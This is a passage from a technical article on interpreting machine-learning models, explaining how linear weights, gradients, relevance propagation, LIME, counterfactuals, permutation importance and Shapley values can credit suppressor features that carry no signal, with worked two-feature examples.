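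Sparse weights can also leave out informative features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that contain the same signal. An L1 penalty may keep either one and drop the other, more or less arbitrarily, so a zero weight does not show that a voxel lacks information. They add that when only one of two voxels contains signal and their noise is correlated, least squares and both kinds of penalized regression give the voxel without signal a negative weight.

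A penalty can still help when data are scarce, because it often improves the prediction, and a better prediction tends to give a better pattern. Haufe and colleagues also suggest penalizing the pattern itself, by regressing the features on the output with a penalty on the slopes. This lets researchers apply their beliefs about which brain regions are active directly to the pattern, which is what those beliefs are about.

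### When filter and pattern coincide

A weight vector w can safely be read as a pattern if multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σₓ leaves its direction unchanged, so that Σₓw is parallel to w. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives this condition in its study of activations inside language models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that the condition holds for every possible filter only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

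If the features are uncorrelated but have different variances, each pattern entry is proportional to the feature's weight times its variance. The weight and the pattern entry then have the same sign, and one is zero exactly when the other is, though their relative sizes across features can differ. Correlated features can also satisfy the condition in special cases. For example, two equally good thermometers that share some noise get equal weights and equal pattern entries.

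One possible remedy is to whiten the features first, replacing them with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that filter and pattern coincide. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations and related techniques and found that the benefit varied widely between attribution methods. In the two-feature Gaussian example, which they also analyzed, the second feature keeps a non-zero weight after whitening.

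Working through the numbers shows why. One common form of whitening, called sphering, turns the two features into

z₁ = 0.82x₁ − 0.32x₂

z₂ = −0.32x₁ + 1.64x₂

The best weights on these are proportional to (1, −0.39). The weight on z₂ now correctly reflects an association with the target, because z₂ contains some of x₁ and therefore some of y. But z₂ is no longer the original second feature, so displaying its weight at the position of x₂ repeats the earlier mistake in a milder form.

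### What patterns add and what they miss

For the most common linear model, the formula does not reveal anything that a much simpler analysis would miss. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y). Multiplying by Σₓ to get the pattern cancels the inverse:

Σₓw = ΣₓΣₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The pattern is therefore proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which anyone can calculate one feature at a time without training a model. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, the classifier in the (1, 2) example, whose pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that combining features improves the prediction but doesn't make the result any more interpretable than analyzing each feature separately.

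The equivalence is not exact for penalized models or for other measures of error, such as the one used in logistic regression. The patterns of these models depend on how well the model fits, and in the simulation they were no better than the simple covariance. The formula is most useful when there is no known target to compare with the features. For example, the analysis had to extract the alpha rhythms from the EEG data before anyone could ask where they appeared.

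A pattern also can't be better than the model output it is based on. If the model extracts the signal poorly, channels that contain only noise will show up in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, support this advice with brain-imaging data. They found that patterns were much more reliable than raw regression weights, and that patterns became more reliable as prediction accuracy rose. They also proved that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a low error in the importance scores, since a pattern can be consistently wrong.

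In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023), Mauri, Cerri and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so two models that make the same predictions have the same pattern even if they use different features. To demonstrate this, they trained two models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. One could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had an average error within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked nearly identical and extended over areas that one or both models had never used.

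Mauri and colleagues conclude that patterns should not be used to explain how a model makes its predictions. That seems right, and it limits what a pattern can do in an audit. A bank can't tell from the pattern whether its model uses an applicant's age, because the entry for age may be large merely through age's correlation with the output. But patterns are suited to finding where ageing shows up in the brain, a question on which two accurate models ought to agree. Haufe and colleagues proposed them for that purpose.

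A pattern entry does not identify a cause. If a mental task also raises the heart rate, a channel that records only the heart will covary with the task and appear in the pattern. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. If the experimenter controls the stimulus, a forward model supports clear conclusions about which features the stimulus affects. If the target is the person's response, a feature that is irrelevant in the forward model is probably not a cause of the response, but a relevant feature may or may not be one.

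The weights of a forward model can also mislead when it has several correlated sources. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss models that predict a voxel's activity from many properties of a picture. Even if the voxel responds only to faces, the model can give weight to properties that have nothing to do with faces, if together they track when faces tend to appear. As in a backward model, the weight of each property depends on which others are in the model. The one-output formula avoids this because it relates each feature to a single quantity.

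Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting the accuracy of models instead of their weights. In the searchlight method, researchers train a separate classifier on each small region of the brain and map how well each one performs. High accuracy shows that a region contains information about the target. However, the method cannot locate the information within the region, and a suppressor inside the region can raise the classifier's accuracy.

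These results concern linear models, for which one pattern describes every case. Later work, such as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), extends patterns to individual predictions of non-linear models.

### How often high weights are false alarms

The examples so far show that weights can mislead, but not how often they do. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues had used special cases with a weak signal. They tested a wider range of conditions with electrocorticography, which records brain activity from electrodes inside the skull.

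They took five minutes of recordings from a resting epilepsy patient and kept the 38 good-quality channels. They then divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to some channels in the A trials. The noise was therefore realistic, and they knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8 and the number of channels with signal from 2 to 38. For each combination they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, and a sparse linear classifier, which can drop whole channels.

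On average, the weights resembled the added signal fairly well. For the support vector machine, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional, was 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 across whole channels. For the sparse method, it was 0.58 and 0.72. Both classifiers sometimes ranked signal-free channels above channels with signal, but only when the signal was weak. In most cases a signal-free channel was unlikely to be among the ten highest-ranked, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels. Testing each channel separately also wrongly flagged some signal-free channels when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 4.

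This is good evidence against dismissing every weight map as meaningless, since a high weight in data like these often marks a channel with signal. But a favourable success rate in one set of simulations does not refute Haufe and colleagues' argument that a high weight is not by itself evidence of signal. The rate also depends on the noise, because suppressors get their weights from correlated noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda took all their noise from a single patient, and they list the correlation between channels among the things they did not vary.

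The effect of signal strength probably comes more from the classifiers than from suppression itself. In the two-feature Gaussian example, the best weights are (1, −1.01) at any signal strength. But a support vector machine also penalizes large weights, so it gains little from cancelling noise once the signal alone separates the classes. A method that used all the available information would still put weight on the suppressor.

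The support vector machine's weights were most trustworthy when many channels contained signal, which is not the most typical case. In 16 real datasets that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda examined, only about 2% to 20% of channels responded selectively to pictures of human faces. They concede that it is hard to tell which of their simulated conditions a real dataset resembles, and they recommend comparing several measures, including tests of individual channels.

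## How gradient and relevance methods inherit the filter

A neural network has no single list of weights to read, so people explain its predictions with methods that score the features of one case at a time. These methods are easiest to understand on a linear model, where the most popular ones return the filter itself or the filter multiplied by the input, so they credit suppressors for the same reason that raw weights do.

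### Gradients and their products on a linear model

The gradient of a model's output gives how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For images, researchers often display it as a saliency map. A linear model's output is w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature, so its gradient is w for every input. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly perturbed copies of the input, also returns w, because all the copies have the same gradient.

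Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, which gives w ⊙ x. In the Gaussian example with weights (1, −1.01), x₂ gets a score of −1.01x₂, which is zero only when x₂ is zero.

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or the average of the data. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

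score of xⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

For a linear model, ∂f/∂xⱼ equals wⱼ at every point on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so integrated gradients gives feature j the score wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). The suppressor gets a non-zero score unless its value equals the baseline value. With a baseline of zero, the method is the same as gradient times input. With the average as the baseline, it matches the formula Chen and colleagues give for one version of the Shapley value. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input rather than derivatives back through the network, also gives wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) on a linear model.

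The table shows the results of these methods for the earlier case of x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, where the model assigns y = +1 a probability close to 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Gradient times input, or integrated gradients from zero | −0.20 | 1.01 |
| Integrated gradients from the average of the −1 class | 0.80 | 1.01 |

With a zero baseline, the only informative feature, x₁, counts slightly against the prediction, and the suppressor, x₂, contributes everything in its favour. The two scores correctly add up to the output of 0.81, but someone who took them as evidence about y would get the features' roles backwards. Using a class average as the baseline changes the score of x₁ but not of x₂, because x₂ averages zero in both classes.

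### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box and runs it on many artificial cases. For tabular data, the standard version divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To create an artificial case, it picks a random bin for each feature separately and draws a value from that bin. It then fits a linear model that predicts the black-box model's output from whether each feature falls in the same bin as in the case being explained. The fit gives more weight to artificial cases near that case.

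Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients that a slightly simplified version of this procedure gives when the original model is linear. Each coefficient amounts to the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value inside the original case's bin and its average value outside. Artificial cases nearer the original count more toward these averages. The coefficient thus resembles wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), with the bin's average in place of the exact value xⱼ.

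A test of the formula used the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight other features that the function did not depend on. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. The first two differ in size, although the function's weights are equal in size, because the case being explained lay at a different point in each feature's range.

Garreau and von Luxburg also found that a small change in settings can reduce a feature's LIME coefficient to zero. The bandwidth controls how quickly an artificial case loses influence with distance. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero, although the function used x₂ as much as before. At that setting, the feature's average happened to be the same inside and outside the bin. A zero coefficient from LIME is therefore not evidence that the method has detected a suppressor, because an informative feature can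 also have a coefficient of zero.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same researchers proved that the default software also gives a linear function's features coefficients proportional to their weights, and ignores features the function does not use. They call this property desirable, and it is for describing the function. But 10x₁ − 10x₂ has the same form as a model that subtracts x₂ to cancel noise, so LIME would credit x₂ in that model too. LIME draws each feature separately, so its artificial cases lack the correlation that gave x₂ its weight.

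### The nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would lead to a different decision, usually the version closest to the original. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough.

For a linear classifier without an offset, the decision changes where w·x = 0. If w has length 1, the shortest way from x to that boundary runs along w. Moving a distance t along it gives

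w·(x − tw) = w·x − t

which is zero when t = w·x. The nearest counterfactual is therefore

x* = x − (w·x)w

In the Gaussian example, the unit-length filter is about (0.70, −0.71). For the input (1, 0), the nearest counterfactual is about (0.51, 0.50), so both features change by about 0.5. Wilming and colleagues warn that people could wrongly infer from the change in x₂ that it is correlated with the decision or even causally influences it. Their formulas for counterfactuals and integrated gradients appear to contain small errors, but these do not affect their conclusion that both methods involve the suppressor.

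The result depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance ignores that x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together, so a change that raises one and lowers the other counts as short even though the data rarely contain such changes. With a distance that accounts for the noise covariance Σ, the shortest change runs along Σw instead of w. In this example, Σw is proportional to (1, 0), the signal's pattern, so the nearest counterfactual for (1, 0) is (0, 0), which leaves the suppressor unchanged.

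### The same filter with a different signal

With ordinary distance, all these methods use the model, the case and at most some facts about each feature on its own, but not the correlations between features. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* why this information is not enough. In the example x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, the filter has to be perpendicular to the distractor's direction, (1, 1), so it has to turn when that direction changes. A change in the signal's direction may require only a new length or sign for the filter, or no change.

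Suppose the data were instead

x₁ = 2y + d

x₂ = y + d

Here x₁ − x₂ again equals y, so the best model is unchanged, but x₂ now contains the target. For the input (4, 3), gradient times input gives scores of +4 and −3 in both situations. The model and the input alone are not enough to tell whether x₂ is informative. The pattern differs between the situations because it uses the covariance of the data. It is (1, 0) in the original example and (2, 1) in the new one.

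### Why the noise cancels forwards but not backwards

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear model does. In many networks, the neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, the neurons with positive sums together form a linear function, and the network's gradient is the filter of that function.

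Kindermans and colleagues divide each neuron's input into signal and distractor, x = s + d, where d is now a vector. The signal s is the part that varies with the neuron's output. The distractor d is the rest, which the weights w of a well-trained neuron cancel, so w·d = 0.

In the earlier case with y = 1 and a disturbance of 3, the input to x₁ − x₂ is

(4, 3) = (1, 0) + (3, 3)

In the forward pass, from input to output, the distractor contributes 1 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 0. An attribution method that multiplies the weights by the input in the backward pass, from output to input, never adds these two contributions together. It reports them separately:

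w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d = (1, 0) + (3, −3) = (4, −3)

The suppressor's score of −3 comes entirely from the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of many heat maps to such leftovers.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons one layer at a time. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes it, every neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

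Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i, aᵢ is its output, wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the sum that neuron j computes. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the neurons' constant terms absorb.

For ReLU networks, this basic rule is the same as gradient times input. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its output times some factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. An active neuron's output aⱼ equals its sum zⱼ, so the two cancel and

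Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

where the sum runs over the active neurons. The factor for neuron i is therefore cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, which is the chain rule for computing a gradient. At the input layer, cᵢ is the gradient and aᵢ is the feature's value. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, accordingly classify the basic rule as a gradient method.

Researchers still use gradient times input on current models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes relevance in language models with a modified form of it, because standard software can calculate it quickly. Language models also contain attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. Some newer versions of LRP hold the attention weights fixed, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation that produces them. Neither approach separates signal from distractor in the linear parts of the network.

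### Root points as assumptions about the signal

LRP has many variants with different rules for passing relevance down, and researchers at first chose among them largely by trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) offered a theory for the choice in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They compare an input with a root point, a similar input for which the function is zero. In their example, the input is a picture of a building and the root point is the same picture with the building blurred, so the difference between the two contains only the building.

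It is hard to find a good root point for an entire network, so deep Taylor decomposition uses a separate one for each neuron. If a neuron with weights w has relevance r and root point x₀, its inputs receive

w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (w·x) × r

Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing x₀ amounts to estimating the distractor. The difference x − x₀ is then the estimated signal.

Many root points x₀ satisfy the requirement that w·x₀ = 0. For the neuron x₁ − x₂, every point with two equal coordinates is a root point. If the input is (4, 3) and the root point is (t, t), the scores are 4 − t and t − 3. Setting t = 3 gives all the credit to x₁, t = 4 gives it all to x₂, and t = 100 gives scores of −96 and 97. In each case, the scores add up to the neuron's output of 1.

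Each common rule amounts to a choice of root point. The table compares the rules on two ReLU neurons in the example x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and is active when y is positive, and the other computes x₂ − x₁ and is active when y is negative. The table shows the scores of x₁ and x₂ for two inputs. In both, the disturbance d is 3 and the active neuron outputs 1.

| Choice of root point | Input (4, 3), y = 1 | Input (2, 3), y = −1 |
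|---|---|---|
| Zero (basic LRP rule) | 4, −3 | −2, 3 |
| Nearest root point (w² rule) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only positive contributions count (z⁺ rule) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| True distractor, (3, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The basic rule treats the entire input as signal. The w² rule assumes the signal lies along the weights, so it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The z⁺ rule, which Montavon and colleagues recommend when all inputs are positive or zero, gives the right answer for the first input. For the second, it gives all the credit to the suppressor, x₂, which makes the only positive contribution to x₂ − x₁.

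Guided backpropagation makes a similar assumption to the w² rule. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. DeConvNet, an earlier method, also removes negative values on the backward pass, but it does not use information about which neurons were active in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus developed DeConvNet to show what pattern in the input had activated a neuron. On a linear model, however, both methods return the weights. Kindermans and colleagues therefore interpret them as assuming that the signal varies in the direction of w.

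Montavon and colleagues require the scores in a heat map to add up to the network's output and never be negative. These requirements constrain the total credit but not which features receive it. Every row of the table except the first meets both, although the rows differ on which feature matters. Montavon and colleagues note that a map that spreads the output evenly over all pixels would also meet them.

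### Learning the signal from data

Kindermans and colleagues proposed to estimate each neuron's signal from data instead of assuming a direction for it. They first needed a way to measure how good an estimate is. Let h = w·x be the neuron's sum before the ReLU, and let S(x) be an estimate of the signal in x. If the estimate is good, the remainder x − S(x) should contain only distractor, so nobody should be able to predict h from it. Their quality measure is

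ρ(S) = 1 − maxᵥ corr(h, v·(x − S(x)))

The maximum is over all weight vectors v, so it corresponds to the best linear prediction of h from the remainder. A value of 1 means that the remainder has no linear relation to the neuron's output.

In the two-feature example, suppose y and the disturbance d have equal variance. If we assume that the signal lies along the weights, we estimate it as (0.5y, −0.5y). Subtracting this estimate leaves 0.5y + d in both features, which has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ is 0.55. Subtracting the true signal, (y, 0), leaves (d, d), which is uncorrelated with y, so ρ is 1.

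An estimate that treats the entire input as signal leaves no remainder, so ρ cannot be used to detect that the estimate includes the distractor. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule both assume that the entire input is signal. Kindermans and colleagues left this estimate out of their comparison of ρ values.

For a linear neuron, suppose the estimated signal is a fixed direction times the output, S(x) = ah. The estimate reaches a ρ of 1 when a is the neuron's pattern, Cov(x, h) / Var(h), the same formula as in brain imaging. A ReLU neuron needs a refinement because it outputs zero whenever h is negative. Its weights have to cancel the distractor only when h is positive, and the distractor may look different in those cases. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative h. The pattern for positive h is

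a₊ = (E₊[xh] − E₊[x]E[h]) / (w·(E₊[xh] − E₊[x]E[h]))

where E₊ is an average over the cases with positive h and E is an average over all cases. The denominator sets the scale so that w·a₊ = 1. If the relation between input and output is linear, this two-regime estimator gives the same result as the linear one.

Two attribution methods follow from this estimator. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass for a gradient but replaces each neuron's weights w with a₊. The result is an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with w ⊙ a₊ and produces a heat map of contributions to the output. For the model x₁ − x₂, these products are

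w ⊙ a₊ = (1, −1) ⊙ (1, 0) = (1, 0)

so the suppressor gets no credit. Once the patterns are available, an explanation takes about as long to compute as an ordinary gradient.

### The tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators in 2017 on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier widely used at the time. They learned the patterns from half the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the other half to find the best v for each neuron, then measured ρ on 50,000 new images.

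Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the remainder and the neuron's output. The weight directions removed somewhat more in the first layer, but little more than random directions in higher layers. The learned patterns removed much more in every layer. The linear and two-regime estimators performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. The two-regime estimator performed best in the final dense layers, where every neuron receives input from the entire previous layer.

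This suggests that the weights of a real network, like those of the two-feature model, depend largely on what they have to cancel. But ρ measures the signal for each neuron's own output, not for the object in the photograph. A neuron might respond to lighting so that a later neuron can subtract it. Its pattern would correctly point to pixels that reveal the lighting, even if the lighting were unrelated to the object.

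The second test used complete heat maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. They measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. The two-regime estimator produced by far the fastest drop. Treating the entire input as signal came next, just ahead of using the weight directions. The linear estimator, which solves the two-feature example exactly, beat only a random order.

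This is a faithfulness test, so methods score well by finding pixels that affect the output, including suppressors. It therefore provides no direct evidence about which estimator best avoids crediting suppressors. Another reason for caution, noted in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), is that earlier work found many methods with modified backward passes do well in such tests even though their heat maps hardly respond to changes in the network's weights.

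### Problems with patterns in deep networks

The guarantee that PatternAttribution gives a suppressor no credit covers a single linear layer. It can fail as soon as the same calculation takes two layers. Suppose a hidden layer computes

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂

h₂ = 0.5x₂

and the output is h₁ − h₂. This network still computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y. Since h₂ contains only the disturbance, the output's pattern is (1, 0), and all the relevance goes to h₁. But h₁ equals y + 0.5d, so it still contains some of the disturbance and is correlated with x₂. If y and d have equal variance, the pattern of h₁ is (1.2, 0.4). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −0.5) gives final scores of 1.2y for x₁ and −0.2y for x₂.

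The suppressor gets credit because PatternAttribution treats everything that varies with h₁ as signal, including noise that the next layer removes. The example also shows that PatternAttribution can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, whereas integrated gradients gives them the same scores.

In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) built a small ReLU network whose output rises with x₁ − x₂ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. As before, x₂ contained only noise. Integrated gradients gave x₂ substantial credit. PatternAttribution gave x₂ none, but on the flat part it gave x₁ none either, because the gradient there is zero. To solve both problems, they averaged the pattern-based gradients along the line from a baseline to the input.

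They also repeated the image-patch test on VGG-16, where their combined method did better than the nine others tested. PatternAttribution performed only about as well as guided backpropagation and several methods that average gradients, even though Kindermans and colleagues had used this kind of test to support it.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a more serious problem. They gave the later layers of VGG-16 random weights, which ruins the network's predictions, but the heat maps from PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule stayed almost the same, apart from occasional reversals of sign. Heat maps for different classes were also nearly identical, such as the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule did not have this problem.

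There is a proof of why this happens for the z⁺ rule. Each layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries. After many such multiplications, almost any starting vector ends up pointing in the same direction, and the later layers can change only its overall scale. Researchers usually rescale heat maps to a standard range, which removes that difference too.

The proof does not cover PatternAttribution, but Sixt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Computing a pattern multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which pulls them toward the directions in which the data vary most. In a single layer, this multiplication removes the suppressor's credit. Over many layers, it seems to erase the information about which class the network predicted, so a clear heat map of an elephant may mostly reflect what stands out in photographs.

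Sixt and Landgraf (2022) also criticize the theory of root points in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They consider two ways of choosing root points in a ReLU network. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the scores equal the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. With root points at zero, this is gradient times input, which credits suppressors. If the root points move with the input, their movement also affects the scores. Since the theory does not restrict this movement, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

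They also checked whether the usual rules meet the theory's conditions. The calculation is valid only if an input and its root point lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function. In a small network with random weights, every rule they tested placed some root points outside that region. The theory therefore doesn't justify preferring the root points behind PatternAttribution to any others. The case for them depends on how well the learned patterns separate signal from distractor, which is easy to check in a linear model and much harder in a deep network.

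## Methods that remove or replace features

Gradient and relevance methods work from a model's weights. Other methods treat the model as a black box, remove a feature or replace its values, and measure what changes. Most of these methods credit a suppressor because it improves predictions, so removing it makes them worse. They do this even though they seem better suited than gradient and relevance methods to finding out what matters, since several of them compare predictions with real outcomes.

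### Shuffling a feature

The statistician Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001. The method shuffles one feature's values among a set of cases, runs the trained model on them again, and takes the drop in accuracy as the feature's importance. Shuffling keeps the feature's distribution but breaks its link with the target and with the other features.

In the Gaussian example, the best model computes x₁ − 1.01x₂. The table compares shuffling with two other ways of removing a feature.

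| Treatment of the feature | Accuracy if applied to x₁ | Accuracy if applied to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Replaced with its average, zero | 50% | 86.8% |
| Left out, and a new model trained | 50% | 86.8% |
| Shuffled | 50% | 80.9% |

Shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, to below that of a model that never had x₂, although x₂ is independent of the target. The trained model still subtracts 1.01x₂, but the shuffled value comes from a different case, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The subtracted quantity has a variance of c²s₁² = 0.512. With the true x₂, the subtraction lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, but with a shuffled x₂ it raises the variance to 0.8 + 0.512 = 1.312, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1/√1.312) = 80.9%. In the earlier case with x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, the model's score is +0.81. If shuffling replaces the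 −1 with +1, the score becomes −1.21 and the model's prediction is almost certainly wrong.

A new model trained without x₂ would not subtract anything, so retraining measures only the information that x₂ adds. Retraining still gives x₂ an importance of 10 points.

Scores from shuffling and retraining can differ more for redundant features. Suppose the data contained a copy of x₁, and the model used the average of the two. Shuffling one of them would lower accuracy, but retraining without it would not. An informative feature can therefore score zero under retraining, while a suppressor that no other feature can replace keeps a positive score.

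An advantage of permutation importance over weights is that it does not depend on a feature's units. When s₂ is 0.01, x₂ has about 72 times the weight of x₁, but its permutation importance stays the same because the quantity the model subtracts has the same variance. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the increase in squared error. If we scale the model so that x₁ has a weight of 1, the formulas give 2 + 2c²s₁² for x₁ and 2c²s₁² for x₂ (3.02 and 1.02 in this example), so the suppressor x₂ can't outrank x₁ here.

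With more features, an input that is independent of the target can receive more credit than the inputs that contain the signal. In the earlier example with eleven sensors, the eleventh records only the disturbance that the other ten share. Suppose a model averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, and every source has a variance of 1. Shuffling one of the ten raises the squared error by 0.04, because the other nine still contain the signal. Shuffling the eleventh raises it by 2, which is fifty times as much.

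### Partial dependence and conditional averages

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes. For each value of the feature, the method inserts that value into every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs. In the Gaussian example, x₁ averages zero over all cases, so the curve for x₂ is

average of (x₁ − 1.01x₂) over all x₁ = −1.01x₂

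This is a straight line with the slope of the model's weight.

A different curve uses only cases that really have the value in question. It plots the conditional average of the output given x₂. Among cases with a particular x₂, the noise they share makes x₁ average 1.01x₂, so the conditional average is

1.01x₂ − 1.01x₂ = 0

for every value of x₂. At x₂ = 1, for example, the partial dependence plot combines x₂ = 1 with values of x₁ that average 0, and the output averages −1.01. In the real cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 1.01 and the output averages 0.

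The flat curve correctly shows that x₂ alone gives no information about the target. The curve is flat because the model's output is unrelated to x₂, which is also why the pattern's entry for x₂ is zero. If a penalty on the weights leaves some shared noise in the output, the curve will slope.

Conditional averages can vary with a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Wilming and colleagues also cite work that found conditional averages misleading when features interact.

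### What a set of features is worth

Shapley values extend the idea of removal from single features to sets of features. Imagine that the features join a team one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which the team's worth rises when the feature joins:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include feature j. The first factor is the probability that exactly the features in S join before j. The value function v gives the worth of each set. With two features, the formula for x₂ becomes

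φ₂ = ½[v(x₂) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₁)]

The first half is what x₂ adds on its own, and the second is what it adds to x₁. Shapley's rule does not specify v, and different choices of v give a suppressor very different scores.

One choice is the marginal expectation, which fixes the features in S at their values in the case being explained, draws the others from the data without regard to those values, and averages the output, as partial dependence does. It gives v(x₁) = x₁, v(x₂) = −1.01x₂ and v(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 1.01x₂. Both halves of the formula then credit x₂ with −1.01x₂, so its attribution is its weight times its value.

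Another choice is the conditional expectation, which averages the output over cases that match the explained case on the features in S. Now v(x₂) is zero, because the conditional average is flat. For x₁, the formula that Wilming and colleagues derived simplifies to

v(x₁) = 0.36x₁ + 0.64 tanh(x₁/0.8)

where tanh(x₁/0.8) is the average of y given x₁. The share of x₂ is half of what it adds to x₁:

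φ₂ = ½[0.64(x₁ − tanh(x₁/0.8)) − 1.01x₂]

The term with x₁ is the amount of noise that someone who knew only x₁ would expect the model to subtract, and 1.01x₂ is the amount it actually subtracts. The share of x₂ is half the difference between the two, so it also depends on x₁. When x₂ = −1, its share is 0.52 if x₁ is −0.2 but only 0.18 if x₁ is −2. The marginal share of x₂ would be 1.01 in both cases.

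A third choice is the proportion of the target's variance that a model explains, R², with a new regression for each set of features. R² is 0.556 for x₁ alone, zero for x₂ alone and 0.776 for both. The share of x₂ is therefore

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.776 − 0.556) = 0.110

or about a seventh of the total. The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for this case gives −0.111 instead, because it rescales the weights of the two-feature model to unit length. A negative share is impossible with refitted regressions, since adding a feature to least squares never lowers R² on the data used for the fit.

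Refitting is slow when there are many features, so a variant keeps the weights of the full model. For standardized features, R² equals the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target, so the variant defines the worth of a set as the sum of these products over its features. Since x₂ has zero correlation with the target, its product is zero whatever its weight. The table gives all four results. The first two rows are for the output of 0.81 at x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, and the other two are for the whole model.

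| Value function | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation of the output | −0.20 | 1.01 |
| Conditional expectation of the output | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Explained variance, models refitted | 0.666 | 0.110 |
| Explained variance, weights fixed | 0.776 | 0 |

The zero in the last row comes from multiplying by the correlation, not from the logic of Shapley values. Multiplication also produces odd results for features slightly associated with the target. In the earlier table from Nickerson and Brown, this variant gives a feature with a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of −0.26 a share of about −0.03, even though adding the feature raises R² from 0.19 to 0.24.

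### The dispute over correlated features

If all features are independent, the marginal and conditional expectations are the same. When features are correlated, each expectation has a drawback that affects other features as well as suppressors.

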